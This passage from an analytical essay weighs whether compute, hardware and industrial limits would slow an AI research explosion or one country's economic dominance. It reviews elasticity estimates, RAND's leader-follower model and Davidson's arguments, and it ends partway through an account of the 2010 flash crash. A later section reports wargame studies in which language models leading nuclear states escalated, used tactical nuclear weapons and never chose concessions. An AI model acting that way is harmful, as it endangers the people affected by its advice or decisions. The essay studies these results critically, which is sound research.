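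Neither result deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, although the second version is supposed to measure how companies respond to the price of those experiments. They acknowledge that the one-third estimate "could be badly wrong". Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in the same year imply that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. An error in the ratio would affect the elasticity only if the true ratio changed over the years.

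The first version is also fragile. The elasticity falls to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe their checks as giving similar results, but an elasticity below 1 would make labour and compute complements rather than substitutes. The 0.89 estimate is too close to 1 to establish which they are. Taken at face value, it implies a ρ of about −0.12 and a maximum speed-up of about 325 times if α is 1/2, or 30 times if α is 2/3. Research could therefore accelerate greatly even if labour and compute are complements.

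### Newer estimates of the feedback loop

In Tadepalli's estimate, from October 2026, an explosion in AI progress requires two kinds of improvement, and both have to be fast enough. AI has to become able to do more of the tasks in AI research, or the tasks left to humans will limit the pace of research. It also has to need less compute to run, or a fixed stock of chips will supply too few automated researchers.

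Tadepalli measures the first kind by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and finds that it is probably improving more than fast enough. The second is borderline. The computing needed for a given result has been falling at a continuous rate of about 0.92 a year, while research staff have grown at 0.86, a ratio of 1.07. When he varies all his inputs across the range of published evidence, both conditions hold in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations, though he says this figure is not a probability.

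It also cannot settle whether compute is the bottleneck, because his model leaves out the compute used for experiments. The 49 percent is how often AI labour could drive an explosion if experiments were not a constraint. This omission could matter a lot. In the study by Gundlach and colleagues, the part of past progress that did not depend on scale grew at only 0.09 a year, and using that figure instead of 0.92 would lower the ratio from 1.07 to about 0.1.

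Cunningham and colleagues ask more directly how much AI capability speeds up research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They calculate that progress would accelerate by itself if each additional point raised research productivity by at least 15 percent.

Their evidence suggests the true figure is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's effect on productivity was unclear. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. If that gain compounded evenly over the 16 points, each point would raise productivity by about 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and that the effect of each point is growing.

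The comparison of 9 percent with 15 percent depends on an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, which is based on models released up to 2023. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate of tenfold a year, which covers all the ways developers improve their software. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. The calculation therefore cannot rule out that an explosion has started, though the fourfold figure is too doubtful to show that one has.

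They list limited compute among the best reasons to expect no acceleration. Experiments may need more compute, new algorithms may need larger training runs, and the economy may not grow fast enough to pay for either. Two of them wrote in a research note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Software that nobody has the chips to run

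Compute could also matter after the research is done. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) distinguishes the capability that software makes possible from what someone has enough chips and power to use.

The software half of Burtsev's model works like the spread of a disease. A reproduction number measures whether one improvement in AI leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. It equals the boost that better AI gives to research, multiplied by the fraction of that boost that survives testing and reaches the next system, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. When it is above 1, improvements build on each other. In the simplest version, more compute makes progress faster but does not change whether the number is above 1. The time it takes to build each new system, which Burtsev sets at half a year, also limits the speed of progress, because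 an improvement cannot help with research until a new system contains it.

He then adds a hardware limit. He supposes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI (roughly human-level AI), and that available compute grows at a continuous rate of 0.25 a year, doubling about every 2.8 years. If the world has twice the compute AGI needs when AGI arrives, compute must still grow 50-fold to support superintelligence, which takes ln 50 ÷ 0.25, or 15.6 years.

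Burtsev calls both numbers scenario assumptions, and the growth rate is far below what has happened recently. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in the total stock of AI chips of about 3.3-fold a year, a continuous rate of 1.19. At that rate, the 50-fold expansion takes 3.3 years. The table applies both rates to three of his software scenarios, again starting with twice the compute that AGI needs:

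| Software scenario | AGI to superintelligence, software alone | With compute growing at 0.25 a year | With compute growing 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak feedback | 11.8 years | 15.6 years | 11.8 years |
| Stronger feedback | 2.7 years | 15.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Very strong feedback | 5 months | 15.6 years | 3.3 years |

At the observed growth rate, hardware does not delay the slow scenario but adds almost three years to the fastest one, so a limit of this kind would give rivals the most extra time in the case they fear most. If chip growth slowed to 2.5 times a year, the recent rate for new additions, the 50-fold expansion would take about 4.3 years. Burtsev's figure of 0.25 would be more realistic if electricity became the main constraint, because power supplies grow much more slowly than chips.

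The 100-fold requirement is a guess. If superintelligence needed only twice as much compute as AGI, no row would show a delay. Burtsev has no direct evidence for the strength of feedback in his scenarios, so the times in the software column are also illustrations.

In his model, improvements can also build on themselves across the whole industry if companies learn enough from each other, even when no single company could sustain this alone. In his examples, an open group of developers takes 2.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence and a secretive group takes 6.1, even though the open group puts less effort into research.

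### What the companies report

Companies have started to publish their own measures of how far AI has automated their research, and Anthropic's are the most detailed. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also compared its AI models with its researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. The models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

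In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its model development work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. It divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time they took, and rated how far AI had automated each one. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and has not published the list of tasks, so outsiders cannot check the result.

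Research as a whole has sped up much less than coding. The engineers' fourfold estimate is half the growth in code, technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling in the pace of its overall progress. A shortage of compute for experiments could explain the difference, but so could several other things, including the time people need to check AI-written code, which more chips wouldn't reduce. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic.

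AI may also be taking the easiest work first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that can pick apples only up to a certain height. It quickly picks the apples within reach, then stops until someone builds a taller robot. Companies could therefore see a burst of automated improvements followed by a slowdown, even with plenty of compute.

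OpenAI's figures are more relevant to compute because they show AI researchers starting to use a noticeable amount of it. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so that share must have started below 1 percent. A chart from a later OpenAI report, reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, shows the median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. At that rate, 250 working days would cost $150,000, as much as many professional salaries.

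AI systems that do research run on many of the same chips as their experiments, so a company that wants more of one may have to accept less of the other. The constant-elasticity model leaves out this tradeoff because it lets labour grow without limit while the compute for experiments stays the same. OpenAI's figures show where the compute went, but not why. A company might use this much compute on coding agents because it has plenty of chips or because the agents are worth more than the experiments they displace.

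None of these measures shows whether compute is what limits AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly finds the wider evidence insufficient for forecasting automated AI research and warns that extreme scenarios may be hard to rule out in advance.

A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute, and see which speeds up progress more. This would be expensive, so they also propose asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

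## Economic models of when a lead becomes dominance

A rival cares more about the gap between the two sides than about how fast one side can grow, and that gap depends on which side a shortage slows.

Suppose the leader has twice the follower's output. If both double their output every year, the leader still has twice as much after four years. The same is true if a shortage of electricity slows both to a doubling every two years. But if the shortage slows only the follower, the leader's output grows 16-fold in four years and the follower's grows 4-fold, so the leader ends up with eight times the follower's output.

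### When larger economies grow faster

In Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Tom Davidson considers what happens if growth itself speeds up. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. Once AI can do all work, however, an economy can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output. Davidson illustrates the result with this equation:

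Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. With k = 0.05, an economy that starts at 2 grows by 10 percent a year at first, and one that starts at 1 grows by 5 percent:

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
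| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 8 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 9 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |
| 9.9 | 200 | 1.98 | 101 |

The equation gives the larger economy infinite output at ten years, so it must stop being accurate before then. The size of the lead depends on when that happens. If no economy could produce more than 10, for example, the larger one would reach that ceiling in year 8 with a sixfold lead, and the smaller one would catch up in year 18. A ceiling in the hundreds would be too high to prevent a hundredfold lead.

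Davidson says that output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to produce nearly everything. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report, collects estimates of much slower growth, in which AI raises GDP by a total of 1 to 45 percent, most of them over about ten years. Those estimates assume that AI only partly replaces human labour. For AI that can do every human task, the report cites the economist Robin Hanson's figure of 45 percent growth a year, which would double output in about 22 months, roughly the rate Davidson says is needed.

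### Trade and missing industries

Davidson thinks the larger trading bloc would outgrow the smaller one, even if it excluded the largest country, because countries that trade with each other grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if every country got the same AI at once, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

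The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could pass half alone, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. He is presumably multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, since eight times the current 25 percent share would be 200 percent. The ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73 percent of the total. Britain is a weak precedent, though, because it must have started with less than an eighth of world output and had much more room to grow.

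No country makes everything it needs. The most advanced lithography machines come from one Dutch company, ASML, and a country that stopped trading would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more of the best chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third. A leader that had produced more than half of the world's output would then still produce more than half. He thinks a leader might accept the loss because fast growth would soon make up for it. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get better terms.

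This reply holds only if everyone loses the same fraction of output. If a leader with 60 percent of world output lost two-thirds of it and the others lost one-third of theirs, the leader's share would fall to 43 percent, less than the others' combined share. A shortage of one essential machine could cause such uneven losses if the leader is the side that lacks it.

Members of a bloc might also worry about setting a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal actors can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop a bloc united by ideology, or a single country whose government can prevent its regions and companies from splitting off.

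### How quickly followers can copy

Davidson considers copying the most serious obstacle to outgrowing the world. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. The Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American training methods to build its R1 model. Foreign customers can take apart a chip or a robot, or train their own AI on the answers of a system they pay to use.

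Scarce physical resources can make it easier for other countries to copy the leader in AI. The leader needs factories, workers and raw materials to get the most from its AI, and most of the world's supply is abroad. In Davidson's example, American AI tells German workers how to build better robots with the machines they already have. Those robots are then in Germany, where they build the next generation. A leader with too little industry of its own may therefore spread the new industry around the world.

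To stop this, the American government would have to block many sales that American companies want to make, which would reduce American GDP. But its stated policy partly favors exports. The Council of Economic Advisers describes an administration "establishing global dominance through technology exports". It also describes Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan and Qatar. Such a group could exclude its rivals, but its members would still gain technology from each other.

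Davidson tentatively concludes that a leading country or bloc could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop others from copying it. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try it, since the group could overrule companies that wanted to sell abroad.

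One reader of Kokotajlo's essay replied that copying and espionage happen at human speed. If engineers need two years to buy a new product, work out how it was made and produce their own version, the copy is two years out of date at today's pace of progress. If the leader's technology advances 100 times as fast, the copy is the equivalent of 200 years out of date. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a reassessment of the essay, adds that spies in the Industrial Revolution had decades to steal from a whole economy. A single company could hoard its AI discoveries, and spies might have only months to steal them.

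Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying too, and that copying is easier than inventing because the copier starts with clues. This holds if the follower's AI is nearly as good as the leader's. Davidson accepted that otherwise the follower might well be too slow.

This disagreement depends heavily on how fast factories can multiply. A software intelligence explosion must eventually end, and followers can then obtain AI about as good as the leader's. If the industrial build-up still has years to run, they can join it before the leader has most of the world's industry. But they may be too late if the number of robots is already doubling every month when the software gap is widest.

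### One company, and resources in space

Forethought also considers whether one company could outgrow everyone else. Suppose an AI company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. To overtake the $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns, the company must double its capital 8.6 times, or about once a month. At Binder's central estimate of one doubling every four to eight months, this would take three to six years, even if nobody else built anything. Davidson first thought the company would probably fail, but later found success more plausible because it would be using the much better AI available after a software explosion.

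Davidson also argues that a leader could stay ahead after technology reaches its limits by claiming resources in space. Suppose a country produces 90 percent of world output when spacecraft first become able to collect large amounts of solar energy. If it claims 90 percent of the solar system's energy, others cannot catch up just by copying its technology.

This would only preserve the country's share. A country with 60 percent of world output could take nearly all of the solar system only if the first to arrive could shut out the rest, and Davidson leaves open whether that is possible. Other countries would also have a strong reason to resist if they saw this coming. Space therefore affects how long dominance would last more than how quickly it could begin.

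### RAND's model of the gap

Davidson's equation has no term for copying or for shortages. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, built a model that includes both. It tracks how far a leader is ahead of a follower, using these equations:

change in Δx = λx Δx + β × (the part of Δz that hardware permits)

change in Δz = ρ Δx + λz Δz − τ(Δz − Δh), with the last term counted only when Δz exceeds Δh

change in Δh = μ Δy + λh Δh

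Δx is the gap in the quality of AI, Δz the gap in how widely each side uses it, Δh the gap in hardware and Δy the gap in income. All the gaps are natural logarithms, so a gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. The leader also gets a head start in AI quality, use and hardware, and this head start lasts between three months and two years and then fades.

A negative λ means a gap tends to close, for example through copying. At λ = −0.14, the gap halves about every five years. A positive λx means better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster. The other terms link the gaps. Wide use of AI gives the leader experience that improves its AI (β), better AI leads to wider use (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). The term with τ slows the leader when it has too little hardware to make full use of its AI.

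Whether the income gap closes or widens depends on how these forces compare. RAND separates four cases:

| | Plentiful hardware | Hardware limits the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Investment responds quickly | The gap widens if βρ > λxλz | The gap widens if βμ > λx(λh + μ) |
| Investment responds slowly | Same condition, but income diverges later | A similar loop with added delays and no simple formula |

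If λx is positive, both conditions hold for almost any values in RAND's ranges. In this model, a hardware shortage can therefore delay a leader whose AI improves itself, but it cannot stop the gap from widening.

That result follows partly from Sytsma's assumption that hardware has no direct effect on the quality of AI, which means the leader never runs short of compute for experiments. If Epoch AI is right that experiments are the main bottleneck in AI research, the model overstates how hard it would be to stop a self-improving leader.

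### What binding hardware changes

When AI does not improve itself, a hardware shortage can close a gap that would otherwise widen. In an example that RAND calls the "stable gap", all three λ values are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, βρ (0.08) exceeds λxλz (0.0225), so the gap widens. With scarce hardware, βμ (0.01) is less than λx(λh + μ) (0.015), so the gap closes. In that case, the leader must earn the money for more chips before it can deploy its better AI.

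But if μ doubles to 0.1, βμ rises to 0.02 while the other side of the comparison falls to 0.0075, and the gap widens again. The leader's extra income now buys enough hardware to produce still more income, and the follower cannot afford to keep up. The shortage that had held the leader back now protects its lead, as what RAND calls a moat. A μ of 0.1 means spending about 10 percent of GDP, a wartime level of effort. American spending on AI infrastructure is 1.4 percent of GDP, much nearer the bottom of RAND's range.

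"Binding" has a narrow meaning here. The model contains only gaps between the two sides, so a shortage that slows both equally has no effect in it. The hardware term can also slow the leader's use of AI, but not the follower's. The model therefore poorly represents a country in China's position, with capable developers but too few chips, even though scarcity most clearly favors the leader in that case.

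### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the right values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from these ranges:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| λx, change in the AI quality gap | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz, change in the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh, change in the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β and ρ, links between use and quality | 0 to 1 |
| τ, strength of the hardware limit | 0.1 to 0.9 |
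| μ, income spent on hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| Output of an AI worker, relative to a human | 1 to 16 times |

Some of the ranges are based on experience. The deployment range comes from the spread of smartphones, and the hardware range comes from the time it takes to build chip plants and data centres. RAND acknowledges that β and ρ have no precedent.

The benchmark for extreme dominance is a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. About 51 percent of the model runs reached it. In another 28 percent, the gap was widening but still short of the benchmark, and the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer. In the remaining 21 percent, the gap was closing. A longer head start and faster investment both helped the leader. The share of runs that reached the benchmark ranged from 39 percent, with a three-month head start and slow investment, to 62 percent, with a two-year head start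 and fast investment.

These shares depend on the range chosen for λx, so they are not probabilities. Five-eighths of that range is positive, which means about 2,500 of the runs assumed that AI improves itself. About 78 percent of those runs (1,942) reached the benchmark, compared with about 5 percent (82) of the other 1,500 or so. Someone who gives self-improving AI a one-in-ten chance would get about 13 percent from the same runs, instead of 51 percent.

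The top of the range for λx is also partly a guess. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress affects the wider economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the advantage after others have copied what they can.

Of the 82 runs that reached the benchmark without self-improving AI, 80 relied on reinvesting income in hardware and only two relied purely on wider use improving the AI. Leaders that began by relying on wider use usually ran short of hardware as their use of AI grew, and from then on their lead depended on how much they could spend. In RAND's results, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it, and the fastest cases took about three years.

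A hundredfold income gap also does not by itself give the richer country political control over the poorer one. The American economy is already hundreds of times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to the North Korean government.

### Acting before the gap is large

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. "Ecosystem containment" limits where the leader's AI can spread. The figures are the shares of runs in which each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20:

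| Policy | With self-improving AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

In runs where AI improved itself, acting earlier roughly doubled the success rate of strong denial, to about 25 percent. RAND concludes more broadly that weak action taken early works better than strong action taken late. That seems too general for the runs without self-improving AI, where strong denial still succeeded 93 percent of the time at a fivefold gap, and its success changed little when the follower acted sooner. There were only about 80 such runs.

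A follower can restrict the leader's hardware only if it controls something the leader needs. The United States and its allies have most of that control over AI chips today, and they are also ahead.

All the runs assume that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that it reliably does what its operators intend. RAND also worked out a version in which people remain useful. There, wider use of AI raises income less than in the runs while AI does only a small part of the work, but dominance is still possible. RAND has no comparable version for unreliable AI. A leader that had to withdraw its best systems after accidents could lose much of its advantage, even if it had far more chips than its rivals.

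The model also keeps each λ constant, although a follower that is further behind has more to copy. RAND notes that allowing for this could turn an ever-widening gap into one that is very large but finite.

### When national capability levels off

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, start from each country's available resources instead of the gap between countries. Using system dynamics, a method for studying feedback and delay, they expect a country's AI capability to follow an S-curve, growing quickly while skilled workers, water, electricity and data centres are plentiful, slowing as these become harder to get, and then levelling off. Foreign workers and infrastructure can delay this plateau.

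Inputs take different amounts of time to expand. A country with plenty of chips may be unable to use them until it has more electricity or cooling water, and if the shortage lasts, demand may fall before the new supply arrives.

An S-curve would make a head start worth less in the long run. If one country can support twice as much AI as another, it would end up twice as capable even if it started later. Each country's access to power, workers and allies would then matter more than who was first. But the leader might reach the top of its curve years before the follower did, and it could use that time to gain an advantage by other means.

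Clancy and Naugle have not yet put numbers into their model. They assume that growth follows an S-shaped curve, so their curves are not evidence that it will level off. Researchers can use the model to search systematically for shortages, including ones a rival could cause, but not to predict when growth would slow or at what level it would stop. A follower would need to know both to judge whether the limit would help in time.

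They also leave out improvements in chip design and training methods, which could keep raising a country's capability after its electricity supply stopped growing. A rival could also lower the limit on that capability by force. Iran deliberately struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

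## Simulated crises and real incidents: escalation without new equipment

Iran struck those data centres with weapons it had already built. The fourth premise of the physical-limits argument is that installed stock is not enough to dominate others or cause them catastrophic harm. The premise is false for catastrophic harm, because existing nuclear weapons could cause it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that nine states had about 9,600 usable warheads in January 2025, with roughly 2,100 of them on missiles at high alert.

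That leaves open how quickly a crisis could lead someone to use such weapons, and how long a war without them could last before the factories mattered again.

### Missile flight times

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, and one fired between India and Pakistan in less than 10. Leaders have less time to decide, because their forces must first detect and confirm the launch, then alert them.

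These times are physical limits too, but they are set by distance and gravity, and industrial growth doesn't change them. Even at Binder's fastest rate, one doubling every 16 days, an economy would grow by less than 0.1 percent in the half hour a missile takes to fly from Russia to the United States. Leaders would have the same half hour if their economy doubled only once a century.

A missile's flight time covers only the last step of a crisis. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union went from the discovery of missiles in Cuba to the edge of nuclear war and back in thirteen days. That gave Kennedy's advisers time to argue over the options, but was far too short for either side to build a bigger arsenal.

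### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can't experiment on real nuclear crises, so they have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight countries, all controlled by copies of the same model, interact for 14 simulated days. Each day, the countries chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations.

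They gave each action a score according to its severity:

| Type of action | Score |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

A country's daily score was the sum over its actions, and the team averaged this over the eight countries. In the neutral scenario, which began with no attack, the models behaved very differently:

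| Model | Violent actions | Nuclear actions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.6% | 0.2% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |

Rivera and colleagues emphasise that every model escalated at first and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. In some runs the escalation score jumped by more than 50 percent in a day, with no pattern that they could predict. GPT-3.5's score rose the most, from 10.2 to 26.0, an increase of 156 percent (the paper mistakenly says 256 percent). For most models and scenarios, the scores at the start and end did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

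The score is a poor measure of danger. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes models follow instructions and avoid harm, launched 17 times as many nuclear strikes as GPT-3.5. Its average score was still slightly lower, because GPT-3.5 took a larger number of milder actions. GPT-4 scored nearly 10 without taking any violent action.

The countries also built up their armed forces in every scenario. This is not evidence about physical limits, because a country in the simulation that chose to increase its military capacity gained a point of it immediately, without having to build factories or wait for orders to be filled.

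### Payne's nuclear crises

Newer models have played longer games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time on each turn. Each publicly signalled its intention and then secretly chose its action, so it could bluff.

The models chose from 30 actions that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw these only as descriptions, but Payne gave each a number so that he could measure escalation. The table shows how often each model reached four thresholds on this scale:

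| Model | Nuclear signalling (125) | Tactical nuclear use (450) | Threat of strategic strikes (850) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, which lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

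All-out nuclear war happened three times, but a model chose it only once. Payne's games included random accidents, which sometimes replaced a player's action with a more severe one. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step and an accident escalated it to all-out war. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games, so they may also have caused some of the tactical nuclear use.

Deadlines seem to have strongly affected escalation. In games without one, GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use 17 percent of the time and lost every game against another model. When it knew the game would end on a fixed turn, it reached that threshold every time and won three-quarters of its games. A model that looks safe in a slow crisis may therefore be dangerous in a fast one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of other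 scenario details.

### Why other tests look calmer

A much larger test found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 written scenarios about nuclear policy, about half of them on escalation. It varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. On the escalation questions, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

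Part of the gap comes from what each study counted. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, whereas the figure of 20 games in 21 counts games in which anyone used a nuclear weapon at any point. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried a 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, the highest rate in the benchmark, and the decisions were independent, then the chance of at least one use would be

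1 − 0.981^31 = 45 percent.

A choice that is rare on any one occasion can become quite likely over a long crisis. But 45 percent is less than half of 95 percent, so repetition can't be the whole explanation.

The players' goals may explain some of the rest. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a war game in which AI players led two nuclear powers with a border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the designers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. This suggests that the extra weapons mattered less than the players' goals, which would weaken any argument based on how fast arsenals can grow.

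But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they do not claim to have found the cause. Their players could also write their own moves, whereas Payne's had to choose from a list. Even if goals are the cause, this is only partly reassuring, because real governments enter crises with goals too.

Small changes to a question also change the answers. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), models read a fixed history of nine rounds of a nuclear crisis and decided only the tenth. Only the language of the prompt varied. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. In their own test, models recommended nuclear threats or strikes 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. When asked an identical escalation question five times, a model gave the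 same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases, so an official who asked once could not count on getting the same answer again.

### Comparing models with people

None of these results shows whether AI is more warlike than people, because none includes human players. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same game to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three older OpenAI models. The models played 80 simulated games in each configuration. The players advised the US president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. In the second half, an American AI weapon misfired and killed Chinese crew members.

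The researchers compared how often the models and the experts chose each of 21 possible actions. They found no significant difference for 16 actions with GPT-3.5, 10 with GPT-4 and 9 with GPT-4o. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets. The models were therefore not consistently more or less aggressive than the experts.

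Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did. In the team discussions the models wrote, Lamparth and colleagues noticed that everyone got along implausibly well. Real teams may be cautious partly because an adviser objects, and the simulated teams had no such adviser. The game also could not produce an escalation spiral, because players' actions in the first half did not affect the second.

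*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of MBA students in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round, and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students about 17 to 33 percent of the time, which is about as often as the models did in the second round.

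Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round, so some escalation in such games may come from the exercise itself, which gives players a worsening situation and a list of possible responses.

### What such games leave out

In most of these games, an order takes effect as soon as a player gives it. A real order passes through officers who may question, delay or misunderstand it, and the forces may not be ready. Real leaders may also fear for their own lives and families. The only friction in Payne's games was the accident rule, which could only make a crisis worse. A fairer model of accidents would also include missiles that fail to launch and officers who refuse orders.

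The games are also poor evidence of how fast a real crisis would escalate. Each turn in Rivera's simulation represents a day, but nobody has shown that a real crisis would advance at one decision a day, or one an hour. A government could use the games to study how a player might respond to an attack, but not to estimate how many hours it would have to act.

In some games, a language model also decides the results of the players' actions. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that this can itself cause escalation, because whatever the model writes becomes fact in the simulation. Rivera's team used GPT-3.5 to describe the consequences in every simulation, and GPT-3.5 had the highest scores of their five models. They did not expect the choice of GPT-3.5 to affect the results much, but the calmer models were reacting to consequences it had described.

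Matlin argues that nobody should use such games to inform military plans or policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit, and that for now they are best used to test the AI systems. This seems right for the question of physical limits too, because every player in Payne's games began with a nuclear arsenal. The games therefore assume that existing weapons are enough for escalation and cannot test whether they are. Their results are still a reason not to rely on AI for restraint once the weapons exist.

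AI is more likely to advise than to command, at least with nuclear weapons, since seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of the decision to use them. How much such advice would sway a frightened president is unknown, and Jensen and colleagues leave that question for future research.

### The flash crash of 2010

Automated systems have driven each other to extremes in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in about half an hour. US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published a joint report on the episode that September.

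According to the inquiry, a large investor began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index, at 2:32 p.m. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The investor used a program designed to keep its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of that size by the same investor had taken more than five hours.

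High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon tried to sell them, increasingly to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though fewer and fewer buyers intended to keep the contracts. In one 14-second period the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes.

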